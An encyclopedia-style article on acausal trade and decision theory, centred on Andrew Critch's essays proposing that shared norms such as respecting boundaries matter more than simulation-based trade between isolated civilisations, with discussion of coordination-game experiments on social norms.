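# Acausal normalcy: shared norms as an alternative to simulation-based trade

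## Acausal trade and the role of simulation

Acausal trade is an exchange in which each party acts for the other's benefit because it expects the other to do likewise, with no signal passing between them. The usual examples are civilisations so far apart that light from one will never reach the other, so neither can send goods, make threats or check that the other kept its side of the bargain. The idea grew out of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and much of the writing on it is on LessWrong, an online forum. In *Acausal normalcy*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2023) proposed a competing picture of how isolated civilisations would deal with one another, in which shared norms matter more than trades. Both pictures start from the strange-sounding premise that one agent's choice can bear on another's without causing it.

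### Choices that match without contact

A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, and yet both end up poorer if both betray than if neither does. Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, use a very small one. A player sits alone with two buttons. The "defect" button adds $1 to her own payoff, and the "cooperate" button adds $2 to the other player's. The other player has the same two buttons. Neither will see the other's choice before making her own, the two will never interact afterwards, and each cares only about her own money. The player's winnings come out like this:

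| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $2 | $0 |
| She defects | $3 | $1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting pays her $1 more than cooperating. But if both defect, they get $1 each instead of the $2 each they would have gotten by cooperating.

Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of her in an identical room. Any reasoning that leads her to press one button will lead the copy to press the same one. The $3 and $0 outcomes require the two to press different buttons, so she is choosing between $2 and $1, even though nothing passes between the rooms. Douglas Hofstadter named this style of reasoning "superrationality" in 1983. In a passage quoted in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017), he compared it to arithmetic, where schoolchildren figure out what 507 divided by 13 is rather than choosing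 the answer. Two careful children in separate classrooms will both get 39, and a teacher who has seen one answer can predict the other, though neither child influenced the other.

The copy need not be perfect. Oesterheld's near-copies may have lost a childhood memory, play better basketball, or read the rules in Arial rather than Times New Roman. These differences don't affect the reasoning, so the choices should still nearly always match. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* requires only that the two share a decision procedure, which is much less than a whole mind. Chi and Aldred list progressively less similar agents: a near-copy in different-coloured shoes, a copy who has lived elsewhere for a year, an identical twin, a random human, a random alien, and any intelligent being, including artificial ones. The link between their choices weakens along the list. How much of it remains at the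 far end is disputed, and Oesterheld doubts that it is often as strong in practice as the thought experiments assume.

### Causal, evidential and updateless reasoners

Decision theorists agree on the payoffs in this game but disagree about what to do, because they dispute which probabilities belong in the calculation.

A causal reasoner counts only what her act causes. Her choice doesn't affect the copy's, so she assigns the same probability p to the copy cooperating whichever button she presses. Cooperating is then worth 2p dollars and defecting 1 + 2p. Defecting is worth a dollar more whatever p is, so she defects even against her copy. The rationale given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* is that her cooperating is good evidence that her copy cooperates too, but a decision should aim to produce a good outcome rather than signs of one.

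An evidential reasoner treats her own act as evidence of what the other player will do. Let c be the probability that the other player cooperates if she cooperates, and d the probability that the other player cooperates if she defects. Her expected payoff is 2c if she cooperates and 1 + 2d if she defects, so she cooperates when c − d is greater than one half. Against an exact copy, c − d is 1, so she cooperates. If the other player is a stranger whose choice has nothing to do with hers, c − d is 0 and she defects, as the causal reasoner does.

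The gap she needs shrinks as the number of players grows. In a game that Oesterheld adapts from Hofstadter, twenty people each answer a letter with C, which gives every other player $2, or with D, which gives the sender $5. If all of them defect, they get $5 each, and if all cooperate, they get $38 each. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 38(c − d) exceeds 5, which means that a player's choosing C must raise the chance that each other player chooses C by a little over 13 percentage points. With ten thousand other players, the required increase is only a fortieth of a percentage point. The size of the universe matters to the argument because a very weak link to a great many agents can outweigh a private gain.

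Updateless reasoners also cooperate with the twin. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which can access its own source code and a record of all its memories and sense data, and must choose an output. An agent who thinks this way treats her decision as determining what the algorithm returns wherever it runs. *Logical counterfactuals are brittle* explains that in the twin case, both players defect if the shared algorithm returns "defect", whereas both cooperate and are richer if it returns "cooperate", so she cooperates.

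Updateless and evidential reasoners respond differently to new information. An updateless reasoner follows the policy she would have endorsed before learning her own position. Oesterheld illustrates the difference with a devious postal worker who reads the players' cards in the twenty-person game and has become an almost flawless forecaster. He tells a player who is about to post her C that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. If she is an evidential reasoner, she switches to D, because she already knows what the others will do and her own choice no longer gives her evidence about it. But the postal worker tells everyone his forecast, so everyone switches and the forecast comes true. An updateless reasoner instead follows the policy that would have seemed best before she entered the post office. If the others reason as she does, that policy is to cooperate whatever the forecast, so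 she posts her C.

The same habit can require a sacrifice. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid the $100 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. The updateless agent therefore pays after seeing tails, even though she can get nothing back for it.

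Philosophers disagree about these views. Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the twin dilemma. A reliable predictor has already filled a box, or left it empty, based on its forecast of what the player will choose. Oesterheld cites a survey, published by Bourget and Chalmers in 2014, in which about 30% of professional philosophers gave the causal answer and about 20% the evidential one. A causal reasoner can still cooperate in some cases. If she learns that somebody will copy her tonight, she can commit today to cooperating tomorrow, which will cause her copies to cooperate too. But her commitment has no causal effect on civilisations that already exist elsewhere, independently of her, so anyone who hopes to trade with them has to reject the causal view.

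### Many civilisations, out of contact

The debate also assumes that many other civilisations exist. Nobody has found one, and the case for them comes from cosmology. Chi and Aldred describe three ways the world could be large enough to contain many civilisations, any one of which would be sufficient. Space may be infinite, in which case they expect infinitely many civilisations. Eternal inflation, a popular account of the early universe, makes our universe one bubble among many. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics implies a vast and growing number of parallel branches, some very like this one. Oesterheld adds a universe that expands and collapses in endless cycles, with different civilisations in different cycles.

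The assumption is less certain if the universe is finite. Estimates of how rare intelligent life is vary widely, and Chi and Aldred concede that there might then be too few agents for the argument to have strong implications. The claim that the civilisations would be out of contact is much less controversial, since even a ship that left Earth now at the speed of light would never reach most of the universe.

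### The simulation story

Correlated choice links agents who think alike, but acausal trade, as its advocates usually describe it, is more ambitious. According to the LessWrong wiki article *Acausal trade*, the traders need not resemble each other or want the same things, and neither needs direct evidence that the other exists. However, each must be able to predict the other well enough. In Oesterheld's description, each then adopts the policy of cooperating if and only if the other cooperates.

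No court or reputation enforces the trade. An agent might hope to collect the benefit and skip its own part at the last moment, but a partner that forecasts well would have foreseen this and done nothing for it. Because the trade depends on this foresight, it fails if either side forecasts poorly. It also fails if one side is too weak to offer anything worthwhile.

Fox, in *Gems from the Wiki*, which reprints an older text of the same article, lists several ways for one agent to predict another. The two agents may know that their minds have a similar architecture. One may work out the other's behaviour analytically. It may even be enough to know what the other wants and that it is good at getting it. They may also simulate each other by running a computer model detailed enough to make the same decisions as the original. Stories about acausal trade tend to rely on simulation, and Critch retells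 the standard one to argue against it.

Civilisation A is an advanced human civilisation that values animal welfare, and civilisation B values beautiful paperclips. No signal can pass between them, but A can conceive of a civilisation like B and has the computers to simulate it, and B may be doing the same with A. By questioning its simulated B, A learns what B wants and what B would do in return. B learns the same about A, and they reach an agreement through their simulations. Both gain by their own values when A makes some beautiful paperclips, which it doesn't care about, and B makes some animals that live happy lives.

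A wants to know whether B will provide the happy animals, and B will do so only if it expects paperclips. If A simulates B, written A(B), a faithful simulation of B must simulate A to find out what A will do, so A is then running A(B(A)). The innermost A is in the same position as the outermost one. It cannot decide about paperclips until it knows about B, so it simulates B, and the expression grows to A(B(A(B))), then to A(B(A(B(A)))), and so on without end. Each layer waits for an answer from the layer beneath it, and there is no bottom layer to give one. Programmers call the equivalent error a stack overflow, in which a function keeps calling itself until the machine runs out of memory. Oesterheld considers this loop the main technical difficulty of acausal trade, though logicians have found ways around it in some cases.

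Even a single layer of simulation would take a lot of computing. A civilisation's decision depends on how its members, institutions and machines interact, and a model that leaves some of them out may reach a different decision. A faithful model has to carry out all the computing that feeds into the choice. With nested simulations, the amount of computing has no upper limit. If A simulates B in full, A must perform every calculation that B performs, including B's simulation of A. Suppose A and B do X and Y computing in total, of which a and b go on their own thinking and the rest on simulating each other. Then X = a + Y and Y = b + X, so X = a + b + X. No finite X satisfies this unless neither civilisation does any thinking of its own. Coarser models need less computing, but they risk getting the other civilisation wrong.

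### Norms and Schelling points

People who cannot bargain with everyone they meet often coordinate through norms. A norm is a rule that members of a group follow, expect one another to follow, and blame one another for breaking. For example, people waiting for a bus form a queue without negotiating over who boards first, and a newcomer who has never met any of them knows to stand at the back.

A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is the option people choose when they must match each other's choice without communicating, because it stands out to all of them. If two friends lose each other in a crowded railway station and both their phones are dead, each has to guess where the other will wait, knowing that the other is guessing too. The bench by platform 7 would work if both thought of it, but they go to the big clock in the main hall because each expects the other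 to think of the clock.

Critch describes a feedback loop between what is common and what people agree is desirable. Common behaviour stands out, so it becomes the obvious candidate for a rule, and it becomes more common once people accept it as the rule. For example, in a town where most people already queue, a stranger guessing the local rule will guess that people should queue.

Civilisations that can reason about one another but never meet might coordinate in two ways. They could choose particular partners and settle terms with each, as A and B do over paperclips and animals. Or each could work out which rules the others would also arrive at, and follow those.

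## Critch's 2023 proposal that norms matter more than trades

Critch, a mathematician by training who has worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *Acausal normalcy* in March 2023. A few people had told him that thinking about acausal trade was harming the mental health of people they knew. He blamed the way others had framed the subject, with too much attention to the worst bargains a distant mind might force on someone and too little to healthy or ordinary ones. He says he wanted to reassure such readers. His reassurance rests on an argument that revises the story of A and B, the civilisations that simulate each other and swap beautiful paperclips for happy animals.

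### From one partner to a society

Critch accepts that A and B could have something to offer each other without any contact, but he objects to the endlessly nested simulations. An argument about B can refer to B's reasoning about A without carrying it out, much as a person can write "the sum of the first thousand numbers" without adding them up. So A and B could each write a finite, self-supporting argument about the other. Critch cites Payor's Lemma, a theorem of logic that derives a conclusion from a certain self-referring condition in six lines. If he is right, the two civilisations can settle the matter of paperclips and animals by careful reasoning alone.

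Paperclips please only B and whoever shares B's taste. Critch recommends that A instead work out and produce what the acausal economy values (all such exchanges taken together as one market), so that many civilisations reward it at once. Each civilisation that wants the product rewards A by doing, in its own region, something that A values.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a billion civilisations take part, that a thousand of them want beautiful paperclips, and that 400 million want a more popular product. If each civilisation that gets what it wants does one unit of good by A's standards in return, A gets a thousand units from paperclips and 400 million from the popular product. For paperclips to match that, each civilisation that wants them would have to do 400,000 units of good.

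Some civilisations might specialise in goods that few others make. If nearly everyone makes what is most popular, the civilisations that want it will soon have plenty, while those that want something neglected, such as paperclips, may offer a great deal to a supplier. Human economies support piano tuners and makers of left-handed scissors for this reason. Critch doesn't discuss specialists, but his advice is compatible with specialising, since a specialist also has to survey the whole market to find the gaps.

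Critch also thinks civilisations would have some say in what the market rewards, and he calls them an acausal society when he has that further influence in mind. Trades have externalities, which are costs to those outside the deal. If making B's paperclips means melting down ringed planets, and a civilisation C treasures ringed planets wherever they are, the trade harms C. C can't negotiate with A and B, but they can work out that civilisations like C would want a rule against deals of that kind, and such a rule is as simple to write down as the deals themselves.

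A civilisation can also embargo some kinds of trade by refusing to take part. Suppose most civilisations will give nothing to anyone who builds torture chambers for a partner that enjoys them. A civilisation considering such a contract can foresee the refusals, so the contract loses its appeal. No one has to announce the embargo. Like the trades, it works only because others can predict it.

Critch writes that each civilisation gets "some kind of vote or influence" over what the society values. He does not say whether a vast civilisation counts for more than a small one, or what happens when two large blocs embargo each other. Humanity's vote may count for little. Raemon's *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), a forum post meant to calm people frightened of the subject, compares humanity to a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and others not, who have norms and laws among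 themselves. If that comparison is right, humans probably cannot take part yet.

### What is common and what reasoners approve

A rule can govern civilisations that cannot discuss it only if it has good consequences and each civilisation expects the others to arrive at it. Critch relies here on a feedback loop between what is common and what people agree is desirable. This loop lets a newcomer who sees people in a town queuing guess that they expect her to queue too. Isolated civilisations cannot observe each other's behaviour, so they have to reason through the whole loop. The rule they are most likely to choose then becomes even more likely, because each of them can tell that the others are likely to choose it.

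Such a loop will support more than one rule. Driving on the left or on the right is stable where everyone expects it, so a motorist who reflects only on the loop can't work out which side to choose in a country she has never seen. Something about a rule has to make it stand out beforehand. When a reader asked for examples, Critch answered that rules about skins, fences and borders stand out in this way. Skins and fences really exist and anyone can notice them, so it is easy to imagine many others thinking about the same rules.

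Critch believes that people have long looked for such rules through moral philosophy and, to some extent, theology. A moral philosopher asks what anyone who thought carefully about how to act ought to conclude, including others asking the same question. Critch describes two versions of the exercise, one about whether to support a rule as a norm and one about whether to obey it. For example, Ana will support the rule that people should keep their promises if it holds up when she considers Ben, a reflective person who is also deciding whether to support it and will do so if it holds up for him. Critch argues that this seemingly circular reasoning ends in the same way as the six-line proof, so Ana does not have to follow Ben's thoughts about her thoughts forever.

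Critch hedges the comparison heavily. He says that philosophers do this only "very-approximately" and that not all moral philosophy is a good way of doing it. He doesn't expect many philosophers to accept his description of their work, and he says he is no expert and has not read many of their books.

Critch is less clear about human values, and readers have disagreed about how much he claims about them. One thought he was explaining human morality by acausal trade, and objected that people need each other to survive, which is reason enough to consider what others want. Another thought he was only drawing an analogy. His claim falls somewhere between the two. He wrote that many normal human values are probably instances of this kind of reflection, to the extent that it has influenced behaviour.

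A norm's popularity on Earth is weak evidence of its popularity among isolated civilisations, unless the reasons for it would still apply without contact. A shopkeeper who gives honest change has customers to keep and police to fear, but neither reason applies to a civilisation that nobody can reach. Critch sets aside whether civilisations would hold acausal norms for their own sake or as a means to something else, and he expects to find some of each for any popular norm.

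### The norms he proposes

Which norms would these be? A complete answer, Critch says, is beyond him. As a start he proposes norms about respecting boundaries. A boundary in his sense is an approximate causal separation between regions of physical or abstract space. His examples are a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a computer network, a lasting separation between two social groups, and a national border. To respect a boundary is to approach it only in ways that depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side. He offers these norms:

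| Norm | What lies inside the boundary |
|---|---|
| Get a person's consent before entering her home | A household |
| If someone opens her mind to you, give her beliefs that are true and helpful, not false or harmful | A person's beliefs |
| One company should not have unfettered access to another's bank accounts | A firm's money |
| Alien civilisations should obtain humanity's consent in some fashion before visiting Earth | A planet |
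| Civilisations with no causal contact should obtain consent before invading a region with copies of themselves, or with their ideas or artefacts | A civilisation's surroundings |

A civilisation this distant could break the last of these only by invading through the locals, since nothing from it can ever arrive. The locals might work out what it wants, perhaps in the course of a trade, and build it at home.

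Critch gives much less support for this list than for his claim that reasoning takes less computation than simulation, which he backs with an argument that a logician can check. His main evidence for the list is a contrast between the rule about homes and a rule that people should look up each season's fashions and try to copy them. Many people sense that the fashion rule is shallower, and Critch claims this is because the rule about homes involves respecting a boundary. He says he is skipping the full argument for this. He introduces the cosmic rules as the same ideas on a larger scale and gives them no separate support. He calls respect for boundaries "probably pretty normal" from the point of view of acausal society, arguing that moral beings need boundaries to exist and function, and would therefore find respect for them easy to agree on.

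Critch gives a broader list in his summary, where he says that acausal considerations push a bit further towards nonviolence, cooperation, diversity, honesty, integrity, charity and mercy. Nonviolence and honesty follow fairly naturally from respect for bodies and minds, but charity doesn't, because a rich household can respect its neighbours' fences while the family next door starves. A norm of charity would need another argument, which Critch doesn't supply.

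He also expects a norm that norms should not be impossibly difficult for a civilisation to discover in the time it has. He says probably everyone would prefer this, so the norms are probably tolerant of civilisations that are still making up their minds. He thinks it is probably also normal for a civilisation to disagree internally about what the norms are. He asks his readers to take time to consider whether they want such norms to affect their judgement, so that they have a chance to reject them, which is consistent with a norm of consent. His claim that probably everyone would prefer discoverable norms is open to doubt, because a civilisation that has already worked out a difficult norm, and profits from the ignorance of others, has no obvious reason to want easy ones.

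Critch argues that readers need not fear cosmic norms telling a species to stop trying to survive, because most species that exist do so because they want to, and they would not agree to rules against their own existence. This argument works well against a rule that would condemn most of the species whose agreement it needs. It is weaker against a rule that the weak should make way for the strong, because a species confident of its own strength could accept that rule while wanting very much to survive.

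Critch points out that norms are not laws of physics and do not make anyone behave well, even if some turn out to hold throughout the cosmos. Humans who know about consent, for example, still treat each other badly. He strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey acausal norms. He also thinks the norms neither solve the problem of existential safety, which is how to prevent catastrophes that would end humanity, nor make it less important. He does hope that thinking about such norms might help people to be somewhat kinder to one another.

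### Does cheap mean dominant?

The essay was well received, though it did not persuade all its readers. LessWrong users ranked it 52nd among more than 200 posts in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025). Much of the disagreement is about whether norms being easy to infer means that they matter more than trades.

Critch concludes that acausal trade is less important than agreement about norms. He reasons that norms come from reasoning, while trades require simulations that take a lot of computation. But he began by arguing that agents A and B can replace their simulations with arguments. If they can, trades also come from reasoning and avoid the same computation, so this advantage doesn't distinguish norms from trades.

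A better case for norms is that following them requires less knowledge of other civilisations than trading does. To trade with B, A must know what B wants and how B makes decisions, whereas to follow a norm, A needs to know only what civilisations in general would settle on. One reader, restating Critch's idea, pointed out that people can use concepts such as "government", "culture" and "economy" to predict human behaviour fairly well without modelling each individual. Whether civilisations in different universes have enough in common for this to work is unknown. A sceptic in the same exchange doubted it, and suspected that trade with arbitrary partners requires perfectly accurate simulations. If so, norms would be hard to infer, trades would take a prohibitive amount of computation, and most isolated civilisations might have no dealings of either kind.

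Even if norms take less effort than trades, they may also yield less. Imagine that following a norm takes a civilisation 1 unit of effort and yields 10 units of benefit, while a trade with a particular partner takes 1,000 and yields 5,000. The norm yields more per unit of effort, so a civilisation with few resources would follow the norm and skip the trade. One with ample resources would do both, and the trade would account for nearly all of its effort and gains. A reader made a similar point in a comment on the essay, arguing that each method probably has diminishing returns, so civilisations would run some simulations even if most of their information came from elsewhere. Raemon finds Critch's picture useful but calls the topic unsettled in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, and has heard arguments that superintelligences might use a mix of techniques.

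Tom Davidson, in *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, expects trading civilisations to want simulations of our period, because it comes just before civilisation develops the ability to lock in deals. He thinks a simulation would reveal who holds power after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, what they value, and whether they want to trade. Even someone who ran the simulation for entertainment could sell that information to neighbours who do trade. Davidson is not very sure of this, and one commenter replied that nobody can yet be very sure that acausal trade happens at all, because every current decision theory has serious flaws. Davidson's argument could hold even if simulations take a lot of resources, as long as the information is worth more than the resources used. Critch does not estimate what the information is worth.

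A commenter in the same discussion raised a problem with trading with the whole population instead of with particular partners. There are too many civilisations to simulate them all, so each can only study a sample and decide how to trade from the statistics. But one civilisation's stinginess makes no visible difference to the statistics, so it can enjoy what the others provide and contribute nothing. If enough civilisations do this, the arrangement may break down. The commenter was discussing simulation-based trade, but the objection applies at least as much to the market that Critch describes, in which A makes what everyone wants and trusts everyone to reward it.

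Davidson answered that more civilisations also means more simulators. If each simulates a million others, then each has a million simulators on average, however many civilisations there are. Even if every civilisation simulated only ten others, chosen at random, only about one in 22,000 would escape observation. Each could then reward only those it saw being generous to the civilisations they simulate in turn. Davidson thinks this arrangement would be stable once it existed, but he is unsure whether civilisations could reach it. If they did, simulation would again have a role, as a way of checking who keeps to the norms.

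How much civilisations need such checks depends on how they make decisions. An evidential reasoner will take her own free-riding as a sign that others who think like her are free-riding too, and an updateless reasoner will ask what happens if everyone running her algorithm free-rides. Either may contribute without being checked. A causal reasoner will not, unless she suspects that she is in a simulation, where her conduct could affect how the simulator treats her. In a population of evidential or updateless reasoners, reasoning alone could sustain the norms. Critch does not say how many civilisations he expects to reason in these ways, and the importance of norms relative to simulations depends heavily on that number.

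It also depends on what he means by "normalcy". Another commenter found this unclear, and asked whether it would count as normal if people who took the subject seriously ended up spending most of their resources on acausal dealings. Critch partly defines the term by saying he chose the title because humans commonly endorse many of the norms in question. A society could fit that description and still look bizarre to humans if, for example, it asked permission before every visit and never lied, but devoted nine tenths of its stars to making things that only distant strangers would value. Critch's reasons for expecting normalcy concern norms of conduct, and he says almost nothing about how a society would divide its resources, which is where a preoccupation with distant civilisations would most change how people live.

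### Moral philosophy from one planet

In a long review beneath *Acausal normalcy*, one reader agreed with Critch that civilisations would mostly use abstract reasoning, and that it helps to think about the acausal economy as a whole, but doubted that its norms would have much to do with human moral philosophy. The reviewer expected some parallels, because both aim partly at rules that benefit everyone. But human moral philosophy probably contains biases that come from human nature and from circumstances on Earth, while acausal norms would also reflect conditions across the wider multiverse that nobody here knows about. For example, most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals, the curve of a nautilus shell, for a reason no human has thought of, and humanity would then be breaking a norm against them without knowing it.

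Critch's norm about discoverability gives him a partial reply. If nobody on Earth could have found out about the spirals, other civilisations should not blame us for the shells. But we would still not know that spirals mattered, and the acausal economy would still reward whoever made fewer of them. A civilisation that focused entirely on consent and honesty might be attending to the tenth most important norm and never learn of the first.

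One way to tell which human norms are more exposed to this objection is to look at what their justifications mention. Customs about marriage and mourning make sense only given how humans reproduce and grieve. The rule about entering a home can be restated without mentioning homes, as a rule that an agent should ask before disturbing a region another agent maintains. Any civilisation able to reason about its neighbours probably contains such regions, so boundaries are a sensible place for Critch to begin. However, the people who judge that the restated rule no longer depends on its human origins are themselves human, and they have only been able to check it against the societies of one planet.

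## Critch's 2026 argument that civilisations would agree on basic norms

In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch skipped the full argument for why isolated civilisations would settle on norms such as respect for boundaries. He gave a fuller one in February 2026, in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*. There he asks what a very diverse population of civilisations would say if each had to call some kind of conduct either good or bad, and all were trying to give the same answer. This argument doesn't involve trades or require confidence that any particular civilisation exists.

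Critch uses "good" and "bad" in a weak sense that philosophers call pro tanto, meaning that they count for or against an act to some extent without settling whether to do it. If lying is bad in this sense, that counts against a plan that involves lying, but the plan may still be the best one available. Critch doesn't define goodness further. He relies only on the observation that calling a behaviour good tends to encourage it and calling it bad tends to discourage it. Conduct is "Schelling-good" if the population would converge on "good" as its answer. He insists that calling conduct Schelling-good is different from calling it good.

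### Three meetings in Paris

Critch starts with two friends who have agreed to meet in Paris during the day tomorrow, but haven't said where or when. In version A, one of them has lost her phone and her computer. She doesn't know whether her friend has sent her the details, or whether he thinks she has received them. In version B, the phone network and the internet are down across the city, and each friend knows that the other knows this. Critch guesses that most readers will pick the Eiffel Tower at noon in both versions, but will be much more confident in version B, because each friend knows that the other also has to guess. In version C, ten people chosen at random from all living humans join the two friends, and all twelve try to be wherever the largest part of the group turns up. Critch expects readers to be even more confident in this version.

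Part of this extra confidence is ordinary statistics. Suppose there are only two landmarks to choose from, and each person, left to herself, has a 55% chance of picking the tower. The chance that the tower gets a majority depends on the size of the group:

| Size of group | Chance that most people pick the tower |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | more than 99.9% |

In the largest group, about 551 people pick the tower on average, usually give or take about 16. A fall to 500 would be more than three times that variation, so it almost never happens.

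But about 450 of the 1,001 people still go to the wrong place. A larger crowd makes it more certain which landmark leads, but each person becomes more likely to choose that landmark only if people are trying to match each other. Suppose each person pictures 11 others who each have a 55% chance of picking the tower, and goes where most of those 11 go. Now 63% of people go to the tower. If they all realise that everyone is reasoning like this, each can picture 11 people who have a 63% chance of picking it, and 82% will go. After one more round the figure is 99%. These numbers are invented, but Critch describes the same process, in which an option that is visibly a little more likely than the others becomes much more likely because everyone sees its lead and favours it more.

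He then supposes that people dislike walking across Paris for nothing, so a person who is too unsure of the meeting place will stay in her hotel. As the group grows, each member becomes more confident about the most common choice and more willing to walk. Each also knows that the others are more willing, which makes the walk more likely to succeed and increases everyone's willingness further. Critch calls this the Schelling participation effect. It needs an obvious meeting place like the Eiffel Tower to start it, and people's initial confidence must be above some threshold. Below that threshold, people stay in, which gives others a reason to stay in too.

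The process amplifies whichever option is ahead at the start, and which option is ahead depends on who is playing. If the tower starts at 45% instead of 55%, it falls below 1% after the same three rounds. A commenter who had lived in Paris for most of their life thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame, the point from which French road distances are measured. The commenter then tried the puzzle on Google's Gemini model, which picked the Eiffel Tower when asked in English and the Notre-Dame square when asked in French. Critch welcomed the example. He thinks much of the hard work in moral reasoning is balancing the answers of the different populations that a person belongs to.

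### Matching games with real people

To apply this to morality, Critch turns any multiple-choice question into a matching game. For a question Q and a population P, S(P,Q) is the question of which answer the members of P would most often give to Q if each answered separately, with little or no communication, and everyone knew that everyone was trying to give the most common answer. That answer is the Schelling answer to Q in P. S(P,Q) refers to itself, because the respondents are trying to predict how others will respond to it, but it isn't empty, because Q gives them a starting point. His example is "Is Asia big?" A person might hesitate over that because it's unclear what Asia is supposed to be bigger than, but she would hesitate much less over what a large group of humans would say if they were all trying to agree.

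Economists have used such games to measure norms. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber (2013) recruited 199 people through three American universities and described to them a person deciding how to divide $10 with an anonymous stranger. In the "standard" version, the decider starts with all $10 and can give away as much as she likes. In the "bully" version, each person starts with $5, and the decider can give or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same eleven final divisions.

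Each participant first read one of the two versions and rated every possible action on a four-point scale, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". She earned an extra $5 or $10, depending on where the session took place, if her rating of one randomly chosen action matched the most common rating in her session. It therefore paid her to predict what the others would put, whatever she thought herself. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral option because participants might have converged on it just for being in the middle. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average ratings included these:

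| Final division (decider, stranger) | Standard version | Bully version |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Participants largely agreed that an equal split was very appropriate. They also judged taking more harshly than failing to give, even when the stranger ended up with the same amount. When the decider kept $8 and the stranger got $2, the most common rating was "somewhat inappropriate" if the decider had given $2 and "very inappropriate" if she had taken $3. Participants agreed less about extreme generosity. When the decider gave away all $10, 43% chose "very appropriate" and 26% "very inappropriate".

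The ratings helped predict what other people did with real money. Krupka and Weber had 106 students, who knew nothing of the ratings, make the decision themselves. Because taking even a little looked bad in the bully version, they expected more equal splits there. Excluding the nine students who gave away more than half, 37% split the money equally in the bully version, compared with 17% in the standard one. They also expected those who did take money to be more likely to take all of it, because taking less earned them little extra approval. Among students who left the stranger with less than half, 52% left nothing in the bully version and 40% in the standard one. Pooling these choices with data from two earlier experiments, Krupka and Weber estimated that people would give up about $5 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate. The estimate was only $2.67 in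 an earlier experiment with $5 at stake, so the amount isn't fixed.

A rater's position in the game seems to have little effect on the norms they report. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2014) used the same method separately on deciders, recipients and people with no stake in the game, and found that the norms were stable across the three groups.

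These experiments support Critch's assumption that people trying to match one another can find a shared moral judgement. They don't measure how much trying to match increases agreement, since Krupka and Weber did not also ask for people's private opinions. The results also carry over poorly to unknown minds. Krupka and Weber chose the method because common culture and shared experience can make one answer stand out, and their raters had a good deal of both. In related work with Rachel Croson, they found that foreign-born students gave different ratings when matching Americans than when matching people from their home country. So people can adjust their answers to match different populations, at least when they have lived among them, but nobody has lived among the population Critch has in mind.

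### The cosmic population

Critch's population G consists of all plausible forms of intelligent civilisation. C(Q) is short for S(G,Q), the matching game played by all of them, and the cosmic Schelling answer is the answer most of them would give. The game is hypothetical, and Critch doesn't suppose that civilisations are really trying to agree about theft. But he thinks there is a fact about what they would answer, and that humans can sometimes work it out.

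The members of G share only what any successful civilisation would know, such as the value of accurate information and the harm conflict does, and have no landmark like the Eiffel Tower to coordinate on. Critch therefore proposes a principle for pro tanto moral questions. If there is a short, easily recognised argument that one of the two answers helps groups survive and coordinate as they grow, and no comparable argument for the opposite answer, then respondents can expect one another to see the argument. That expectation adds support to the answer.

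Critch leaves open how much support an answer would have. Nearly everyone might agree on it, or only the part of the population that follows this line of reasoning instead of a competing one. He counts an answer as the cosmic Schelling answer if even 50.1% give it, so almost every moral question has one. Good arguments on both sides are no reason to expect an exact tie. But nearly half the population could still oppose a cosmic Schelling answer.

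Critch's argument relies heavily on scale invariance. A norm is scale-invariant if it helps groups survive and grow when applied between individuals, between groups, and between groups of groups. Critch suggests picturing humanity as a tree in which about a hundred people form a group, about a hundred groups form a larger one, and so on. Five such levels are enough for ten billion people. A rule against stealing, for example, can apply at every level.

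Such norms affect who is in the population. Suppose half of all civilisations have norms that let a hundred cities of a million people live together, while the other half collapse whenever they grow beyond one city. Then 99% of individuals belong to the first half. If each individual counts equally, the norms that hold large societies together have a large advantage before anyone guesses what others will say.

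### Why "stealing is bad" should win

Critch's main example is the question "Is stealing good or bad?" He needs a definition that doesn't depend on human property law. Stealing, for him, is crossing the resource boundaries of an agent (or part of a larger system) that is capable of coordinating with others, without its permission, and in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls and possesses what. He leaves out stable predation and parasitism, where everyone concerned can expect what happens. His argument has five steps:

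1. The case for a norm against stealing is easy to make. Anything that keeps plans, resources and boundaries needs some of them to stay stable in order to function, and stealing disrupts them. So most civilisations, weighted by population, would probably develop some norm against it.
2. The case for "stealing is good" as a civilisation's dominant norm is hard to make. Every part would have to spend heavily on guarding its supplies against every other part, and long-term plans would suffer. The exceptions Critch can think of are civilisations with no separate parts that plan for themselves, and ones that use the word "stealing" for something else.
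3. This difference is easy to notice. The argument against stealing is short and general, whereas arguments in favour need more and more contrived circumstances.
4. Respondents who are trying to match will expect one another to notice the difference, so "bad" becomes the obvious choice, and each respondent's confidence adds to that of the others.
5. "Stealing is bad" is therefore the cosmic Schelling answer.

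Critch finds the same need for stability in very simple systems. A bacterium dies if its chemical pathways interfere with one another too much, and a computer can crash if one program overwrites memory that another is using. Members of a commune that has abolished private property still need to know who will use the tractor on a given day.

Critch gives a parallel argument for mutually beneficial trade, which he defines as an exchange that helps each side survive, grow or reproduce. A civilisation whose dominant norm was against such exchanges would discourage what sustains its members. Some trades between members do harm everyone else, and some members grow at the expense of the whole. Critch answers that such growth, like cancer, tends to kill its host.

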